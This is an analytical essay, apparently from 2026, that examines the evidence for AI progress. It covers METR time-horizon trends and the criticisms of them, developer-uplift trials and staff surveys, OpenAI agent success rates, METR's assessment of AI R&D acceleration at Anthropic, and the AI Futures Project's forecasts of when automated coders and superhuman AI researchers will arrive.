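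*How to game the METR plot* makes a broader objection, that the straight line follows almost automatically from fitting a logistic curve. This is partly right. METR's comparison across domains found that horizons calculated from overall scores alone were usually within 25% of those from the full method, so a horizon is largely the model's average score in different units. But converting scores to horizons does not determine how fast scores rise. If each new model had improved less than the one before, the line would have bent downward, and it still could.

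Fithian's result is also an example of the argument that the essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes about all capability measures. A higher score usually means a better model, but equal increases in score need not reflect equal increases in ability. A chart can therefore show which model is ahead and still mislead about whether progress is speeding up. The time horizon is easier to interpret than most scores because its unit is human time, and a buyer who wants to hand over day-long jobs can use it directly. But one would need a separate argument to claim that the step from one day to two is as large as the step from one hour to two.

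### Reliability, context and the choice of tasks

Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart of 50% success does not address reliability at all. Few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. The time horizons published for 50% and 80% success can differ greatly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

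METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar, and the newer figures suggest that reliability has not lagged. Naam's chart shows an 80% horizon of four hours for Mythos Preview, about nine times Opus 4.5's, while the 50% horizon roughly tripled. These estimates are noisy and come from different versions of the suite. Marcus is right that nobody has comparable data for 95% or 99%. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the result would be very sensitive to broken tasks.

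A 50% success rate is good enough for some work. If a program can check the answer and each attempt has an independent even chance, at least one of five attempts will succeed 97% of the time. Repeated attempts do not always help, however, and GPT-5 failed a third of tasks every time it tried them.

Another problem is that the people METR times are new to the task. An employee who already knows the code could be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. A tenfold difference equals 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. If familiarity speeds up tasks of every length by the same factor, measuring AI against such employees would shorten its time horizons without changing how quickly they double. But familiarity probably matters more in long projects, in which case the horizons would also grow more slowly than METR's.

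Nathan Witkin also objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human sample is small and biased. METR's contractors average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended highly ranked universities, so they are a reasonable standard for skilled work but not for the workforce as a whole. The doubling time was stable in ErnestScribbler's checks, so the sample is a better reason to doubt that AI can do a 12-hour task than to doubt that horizons have been growing quickly.

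Witkin's stronger argument is that the tasks differ from ordinary work, and Kwa and colleagues list some of the differences themselves. A program can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its suite, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far for software, where some real jobs come with clear specifications and tests, but it is a fair warning about the rest of the economy.

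For forecasts of self-improvement, the narrow focus is partly deliberate, because AI research involves a lot of programming. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* doubts that even "coding" is a single ability that one number can track, though it accepts that the benchmark may help track particular skills. The best way to settle how much the artificial tasks matter is to look at the work that AI companies actually give their agents. Naam points out that agents doing this work succeed reliably only on much shorter tasks.

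## Measurements inside AI companies

AI companies can observe their agents doing real research, and in 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic released some of their observations. These cover how much researchers use AI, uplift (the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's work), and how much faster a company's models are improving. Researchers can use AI heavily with only modest uplift, and large uplift can come with only a modest gain in AI progress.

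Suppose five agents running all day make 60% of a researcher's job ten times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the researcher then works only about 2.2 times as fast overall. If a typical project used to take 100 days, half spent working and half waiting for training runs, the work shrinks to 23 days but the runs still take 50. The project now takes 73 days, so it is finished only about 1.4 times as fast.

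A company with idle processors could gain more than this by starting other projects during the wait, but OpenAI probably doesn't have idle processors. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra models to more secure environments, and the processors assigned to Astra training experiments fell by 59.2% in a week. According to OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), extra work on other models made up for about 85% of the decline, which suggests that researchers already had experiments waiting for processors.

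### Trials of developer productivity

The cleanest way to measure uplift is to allow AI on a random subset of tasks and forbid it on the rest. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025) notes that the programmers took 19% longer with AI, even though benchmark scores were rising fast. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

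That misjudgment now matters more than the slowdown, because the AI tools of early 2025 are long obsolete but companies still ask their staff how much AI helps them.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, and it reported new data in February 2026. Programmers who had been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. The sample also had a serious selection problem. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back certain tasks for the same reason.

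If AI halves the time a programmer needs for half of their tasks and doesn't affect the rest, it saves 25% of their time, assuming the tasks are equally long. But if the programmer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no saving. METR's estimates are therefore probably too low, and the bias will grow as fewer people are willing to work without AI. The trials also tested open-source programmers rather than AI researchers, whose work includes less programming.

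### Staff surveys and counts of code

A survey avoids the selection problem because nobody has to give up AI, but it relies on the kind of self-assessment that failed in 2025. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the figure from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not a company-wide speed-up.

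In a May review, METR had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company used in its February risk report. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own research showing that people answer such questions badly.

Amdahl's law also makes the 12-fold figure hard to believe. Even if AI did part of a job instantly, the whole job could become 12 times as fast only if that part used to take at least 92% of the time. Meetings, reading and deciding what to do next would have to fit into the other 8%.

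Staff who reported a fourfold productivity gain from the Mythos model may have been thinking only of the tasks for which they use AI most. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the figure more strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy without its AI tools if its technical staff could do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay calls an effect of that size very unlikely.

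OpenAI asked research staff what their teams would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers were 40% of the team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power, according to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November. The survey had 101 respondents, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

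If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 times as productive. The answer about computing power allows a rough estimate of how much the agents raise the team's output. Economists often assume that output is proportional to *L*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*), where *L* is labor, *C* is computing power and *a* is the weight of labor. The two answers are consistent if *a* is about 0.41, in which case the agents raise output by only about 23%. Two hypothetical trades can't establish such a number, but staff could value agents this highly even if the effect on results is modest.

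In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer assisted by a 2024 model (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*, 2026). This suggests that the model is worth more than one such engineer, but it doesn't show how much more.

Counts of code don't rely on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that it still implies an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree.

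A simple model helps explain the dispute. In it, a researcher spends a fraction *s* of their time on code, and output is proportional to code^*s* × other work^(1 − *s*). Eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^*s*, an uplift of 2 if *s* is a third and about 1.5 if it is a fifth. If AI also uses twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the uplift for *s* = 1/3 falls to about 1.6. An eightfold increase in code could therefore mean an uplift above or below 2.

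### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of what agents do for researchers. In mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. By October the median was $2,400 a day, and the top tenth of researchers by use each used at least $23,000 worth. The agents' total running time overtook human working time during the summer, and by mid-August it was 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. These figures measure only use, so they count an agent's time the same way whether it spends a night on a hopeless approach or finds a serious bug.

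Success rates are a better indicator of the value of that work. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rates also vary widely with the kind of work, as the November figures show.

| Work | Completed by agents on their own |
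|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models and serving users | 25% |

OpenAI also grouped tasks by phase of research. From August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Researchers rarely give agents high-level planning, the phase that requires the most research taste. In the September data, planning of this kind accounted for a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced.

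OpenAI had to determine afterwards which attempts had succeeded, because nobody had set these tasks as a test. For the September report, it used an AI classifier to examine the records of agents' sessions, sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If a classifier can judge 60 of 100 sessions and counts 30 as successes, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. People may also discover an agent's mistake only weeks later, when they rely on the result.

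OpenAI changed its method for the November report, so joining the two sets of figures into one trend is risky. The September report also counted successes in which people had helped. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had required at least one human intervention.

Researchers may also have changed what they delegate, which OpenAI warns could explain part of the rise. Suppose that agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks in writing code for running models. If monitoring goes from 20% of the tasks to 60%, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which could lower the success rate. A company could separate these effects from real improvement by having old and new models attempt the same sample of past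 tasks.

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas in its latest models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Infobae reports that another said a person came up with the main idea, but it started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are only a few recollections, but they concern research judgment, which success rates on delegated tasks barely measure.

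### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Neither uplift nor success rates establish that a company's models are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that question directly. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, ending in late October 2026, with a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

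The team held about 15 interviews and saw an unusual range of internal data. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of this data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trains and runs its models, and records of staff numbers, computing power and spending on agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

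METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

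The interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The result also relies on new unreleased models. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 without them.

Anthropic's starting point may explain part of the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. METR acknowledges that the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and a company that is catching up can speed up even if the leading edge of AI doesn't. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's public estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, but this compares one company's internal models with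 an industry-wide estimate over a different period, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has sped up.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9-fold figure is 0.72, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast under this guess. If AI's share were only half, it would make progress 1.45 times as fast.

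The guess rests partly on interviews and surveys, and it doesn't rule out other causes. METR thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by Naam, reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The index has also sped up before. Epoch AI found that the best public scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies began to build reasoning models and rely more on reinforcement learning. So a better training method can nearly double the pace without AI doing much of the research. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so that earlier jump can't explain the new one, but a later change in training methods might.

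The index is also not an independent check on benchmarks, because Anthropic calculates it from benchmark scores. If Anthropic's researchers have become better at training models for tasks that a program can score, the index will rise faster even if the models' research judgment improves no faster than before. METR lists this focus on verifiable tasks as one reason its estimate may be too high, but it also lists signs that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

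The public can check little of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, though he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal, and that its staff still disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

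METR, an outside group that read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, judged that the public version "overall understates" how much AI is speeding up the company's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic, however, considered its own central estimate, just under 2, more likely too high than too low.

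METR's conclusion deserves more weight than a company's claim about itself, but less than a result others can reproduce. METR's staff saw the hidden data and, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a substantial acceleration. The weakest part of the conclusion is the prediction that nothing will slow progress soon. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in computing, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

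### Task lengths in real company work

Naam reaches a much more modest conclusion from other company data. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. METR time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He concludes that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in AI research, and that the gap between forecast and actual ability is widening.

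Part of the 33-fold gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, or 15 times 16 minutes. But that model is older than the ones OpenAI's researchers were using in October, so measuring the newer models directly might give a ratio closer to 33.

The human times may not be comparable either. METR mostly times skilled people who are new to a task, while OpenAI estimates how long a person would need for work its own researchers have delegated. If those estimates assume someone who already knows the code, they will be shorter. Naam accepts that such a person could be up to ten times as fast, but notes that his gaps are larger than that. With the measured four hours as the baseline, a full tenfold correction would leave only a 1.5-fold gap. The correction could be much smaller, since ten is an upper estimate and OpenAI estimated its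 times without timing anyone.

The standards of success differ as well. A program scores METR's tasks, but a researcher wants work good enough to use. One of METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Some company requests are also ambiguous or impossible. If a fifth were, even a perfect agent would never get above 80%. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figures for such requests and for faulty tools, so his estimate of 16 minutes is longer than the raw data would give. Results at an 80% threshold are still very sensitive to the number of such requests.

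The choice of threshold also affects the growth rate. OpenAI published two rates for each month, which are enough to draw a rough logistic curve like those METR uses, if we take the midpoints of the two ranges to be about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Success rate | Task length, March | Task length, October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

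The 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, so the match with Naam's 16 minutes may be a coincidence. Still, the table shows that agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, which may explain why he finds such slow growth. At 50% success, the task length doubles about every five months, slightly slower than the 131 days METR found on its own tasks for models released since 2023.

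Another difference would make Naam's estimates too high. Researchers choose what to delegate and probably keep work they expect agents to get wrong, whereas an agent in METR's tests has to attempt every task. Across all AI research, the tasks agents can complete may therefore be shorter than the company data suggest.

Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of many hours does not mean a company can safely hand over jobs of that length. His 33-fold ratio is much less well supported, because the two measurements differ in their tasks, human times and standards of success, and no study has tested one model on both kinds of task with the same people setting the times. Applying OpenAI's classifier to METR's tasks, or timing newcomers on a sample of OpenAI's tasks, would reduce the uncertainty considerably.

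Agents that are reliable only on short tasks can still speed up research substantially. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time, and instructing the agent and checking the result takes 15 minutes. If the researcher has to redo failed tasks from scratch, each task takes an average of 0.25 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 1.9 hours, so the researcher works about 1.6 times as fast. This is consistent with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone. But if instructing and checking took an hour and a half, using the agent would take slightly longer than doing the task by hand.

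## How forecasting models turn indicators into dates

Even with a precise measure of how much AI speeds up research, a forecaster must define AGI before estimating the year it will arrive. Some well-known forecasts include a knowledge test in their definition.

### Definitions that include an exam

Metaculus's question about "general" AI requires a single system to meet four conditions. It must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask hard questions designed to reveal that it is a machine. It must assemble a detailed model car from the instructions when given suitable robotic hardware. It must average at least 90% on MMLU and score at least 75% in each of the 57 subjects. It must also solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, on the first try.

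Because the system needs to meet all four requirements, the forecast date is the date it meets the last one. If AI passes the exams in 2025, the conversation in 2028 and the model car in 2031, the answer is 2031, and it would still be 2031 if AI had passed the exams in 2020. Leading models have averaged more than 90% on MMLU since early 2025, so better knowledge scores can hardly bring the date forward. The exam could still push the date back, though. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked, so a system that knows virology well might score below 75% on the official answer key.

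The "weakly general" question requires a convincing text conversation, 90% on a test of what pronouns refer to, a 75th-percentile score in SAT mathematics, and skill at the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. It doesn't include a robotics task or MMLU. Current models can score far higher in mathematics than the question requires, but the system must have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training. Developers have no commercial reason to respect that limit, so the median date of September 2027 is partly a guess about whether anyone will train a system within it, or how strictly Metaculus will apply the rule.

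Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI adds up scores for ten abilities instead of requiring each one separately. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. The total rose by 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but knowledge contributed only one of those points, rising from eight to nine. A straight line through the two totals, which are 29 months apart, reaches 100% in early 2029. But the total can't exceed 90% while memory storage stays at zero, so the date depends much more on progress in memory storage than on the average pace.

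### AI 2027's first method: extending the time horizon

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its timeline depends on when a superhuman coder arrives. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define a superhuman coder as a system that does any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 such agents per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

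Jurkovic and Lifland's first method extends METR's time-horizon trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and assumes a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then estimates the horizon a superhuman coder would have. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of human work, and Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's threshold is about 1,000 times the starting horizon. Reaching it takes ten doublings, or 45 months. Lifland's is 80,000 times the starting horizon, which takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months. So two people who agree on METR's data and the growth rate can forecast dates more than two years apart because they assume different thresholds, neither of which anyone has observed.

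The shape of the growth matters even more. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady exponential growth, 45% to faster growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to slower growth in which each takes 10% longer. The table applies these rules to Lifland's threshold.

| Growth | First doubling | Later doublings | Time to reach ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.5 months | Same | 6.1 years |
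| Faster than exponential | 4.5 months | Each 10% shorter | 3.1 years |
| Slower than exponential | 4.5 months | Each 10% longer | 14 years |

The simulation also adds about four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, subtracts about one because companies have better models than they release, and speeds up progress as AI begins to help with research. In April 2025, Lifland's median from this method was 2027. After revisions in May, it was 2029, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2052.

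### AI 2027's second method: benchmarks and gaps

The other method begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks with human comparisons. Lifland and Jurkovic called it saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would average. A logistic curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026. They then listed the ways real work at an AI company is harder than RE-Bench and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace would close each gap. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates.

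| Gap (median months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied tests or feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

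The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months, though these totals are approximate because the medians of skewed distributions don't add exactly. The benchmark accounts for about a year of Lifland's forecast, and the gaps account for most of the rest. Several of the gap estimates are little more than guesses. For example, Lifland's interval for the codebase gap runs from two weeks to a year and a half.

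The largest gap in Lifland's column also comes from a time-horizon extrapolation. The two methods therefore share METR's data and much of the same uncertainty, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

### The dispute over faster-than-exponential growth

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of both methods, mainly of the faster-than-exponential branch. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then regardless of its starting value. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, reaching a ten-year horizon would take less than four months longer, compared with more than two years longer under ordinary exponential growth.

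In this branch, the measurement has almost no influence on the forecast date, which is a serious problem for a method that is supposed to derive the date from the measurement. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's historical data badly and was weakly justified.

Lifland accepted several of the technical points but still considered faster growth plausible, for two reasons given in the forecast. First, METR had found, from few data points, a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–2025, compared with seven months since 2019. Second, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks, because someone who can plan a month's work already has most of the skills for two. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that this may not be true of AI, which has so far relied more on knowledge than people do.

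A better argument for the curve than either of these is that an AI system that can do everything a software company's engineers do, over any period, has no finite time horizon, and steady exponential growth never reaches infinity. So either the horizon grows faster than exponentially at some stage or the milestone corresponds to some finite horizon. But this argument doesn't establish when the faster growth would begin, and a 10% reduction starting with the next doubling was a modeling choice.

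A December 2025 correction to the forecast concerned a different part of the simulation. AI was meant to speed up progress gradually, with the *extra* speed growing exponentially. If AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast now and will make it 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives, the multiplier halfway there should be 1.87. The code didn't subtract one from the multipliers before calculating the growth, so it got 3.06, which made the median about nine months earlier. Lifland and Jurkovic also added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

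### From one anchor to three

By then the AI Futures Project had replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. It simulates the growth of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Its first major milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. The model originally used the time-horizon trend to determine how much effective compute that milestone would need.

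The new model's dates still depended heavily on the assumed shape of growth. One reader set it to ordinary exponential growth, with the time horizon rising at a constant rate relative to effective compute, and got an Automated Coder in 2042. titotal, who thought METR's plain exponential had held up well for nearly a year, wanted the project to show that its new model matched real data. METR's later estimates showed faster growth since 2024, but this could be a one-time increase in the growth rate rather than the start of ever shorter doubling times.

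The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New METR results led them to shorten their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, based on how impressive he found one model, Claude Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling and steady exponential growth, that reduction alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

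In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time horizon has "huge weaknesses" as an anchor. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and forecasters disagree strongly about the shape of its growth. The update added two anchors, coding uplift and AI company revenue, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each chose how to weight the three anchors.

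The forecasters came to prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, because its endpoint is much easier to interpret. A company plainly still needs its engineers if AI only doubles their speed, but it could do without them at some much higher multiple. Uplift is hard to measure, though, because current estimates come largely from staff surveys, which have a poor track record, and from trials that programmers increasingly avoid.

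Companies count revenue carefully, and it has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But a company can raise revenue without improving its models, by finding new customers or devoting more of its processors to serving them. Forecasters also have to guess how much a company will be earning when it first builds an Automated Coder, though fast revenue growth limits how far a wrong guess shifts the forecast date. If the true figure is ten times the guess, the forecast is off by 12 months when revenue grows tenfold a year, and by 17 months when it grows fivefold.

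### The uplift calculation

The simplest version of the uplift method has three inputs: the present coding uplift, a threshold uplift, and the time it takes for uplift minus one to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2, 20, and five months, respectively. The method subtracts one because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference.

The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings. Counting from August 2026, a doubling time of five months gives 21 months, or May 2028, and a doubling time of 3.5 months gives 15 months, or November 2027.

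Kokotajlo chose the present figure from evidence that varied widely. METR's second trial suggested 1.04 for new recruits, which he treated as roughly a lower bound, while responses to Anthropic's April survey averaged 4. The table shows how much the choice of figure matters.

| Present uplift | Doublings needed | At 5 months each | At 3.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 months | 31 months |
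| 2 | 4.25 | 21 months | 15 months |
| 4 | 2.7 | 13 months | 9 months |

The threshold matters less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full AI Futures Model, adds only three and a half months to the forecast at the slower doubling time.

The growth rate comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Some of that growth came from Mythos Preview, which was well above the company's usual trend. Correcting for it gives a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to other researchers who thought the pace was slower.

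Exaggeration by staff would not necessarily distort the estimated growth rate. If people always report three times the true excess over 1, a reported uplift of 4 is really 2, but the reported excess doubles as quickly as the true excess. The method fails if exaggeration increases over time, which could happen as enthusiasm about the tools spreads through a company.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three anchors gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he chose the inputs for all three, and the project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favored numbers that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before he set his inputs for it.

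The forecasters all adjusted the model's output. Halstead thought its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, as he had with AI 2027. The published dates therefore combine simulation and judgment, and they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

### What happens when one input changes

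The dates of milestones after the Automated Coder depend heavily on how quickly AI gains research taste, because someone still has to choose which experiments the coders run. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the project's guess about this rate with an estimate from their TasteVal results. In Kokotajlo's August settings, taste doubled about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the compute multiplier on TasteVal has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025.

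That one substitution moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028 and raised the chance of its arrival before 2030 from 46% to 69%. The share of simulations in which improvements in taste alone keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%.

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend will continue for years, that quickly scored work on one processor resembles work at an AI company, and that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't test, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. Before December 2025, the multiplier took 15.7 points to double. With that figure, taste in the model would grow about half as fast as Kokotajlo assumed, so the direction of the change depends on which part of the trend the forecaster trusts.

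### The November 2026 update

On November 10, the project moved its dates again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The project calls this milestone Top-Expert-Dominating AI. It is close to AGI but stricter, since it requires AI to be better than top experts, not just skilled people, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

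METR's investigation at Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was multiplying the speed of overall progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November had been below 4% even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date.

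| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of each research task Anthropic's AI does | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

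The earliest date deserves the least trust. Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping only the small, unusual minority of their simulations that matched a rough estimate, which treats the estimate as exact. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1.7-fold speed-up a 4% chance, and an investigation would produce that figure 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not. That result should raise the forecaster's probability to 0.024/(0.024 + 0.096) = 20%, which is a large update but far from certainty. METR's own range for the total speed-up is wide. Adding a second condition, that the speed-up in May was only 1.2-fold, also made the filtered forecast later.

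The straight-line extension doesn't have this problem, because it assumes only that progress continues at its recent rate, without accelerating further. It is a stronger argument for a date around the end of 2027. Still, most of the methods rely on Anthropic's surveys, its internal index or its chart of automation. If the company's recent growth is unusual, the methods that rely on this data will all be wrong in the same direction.

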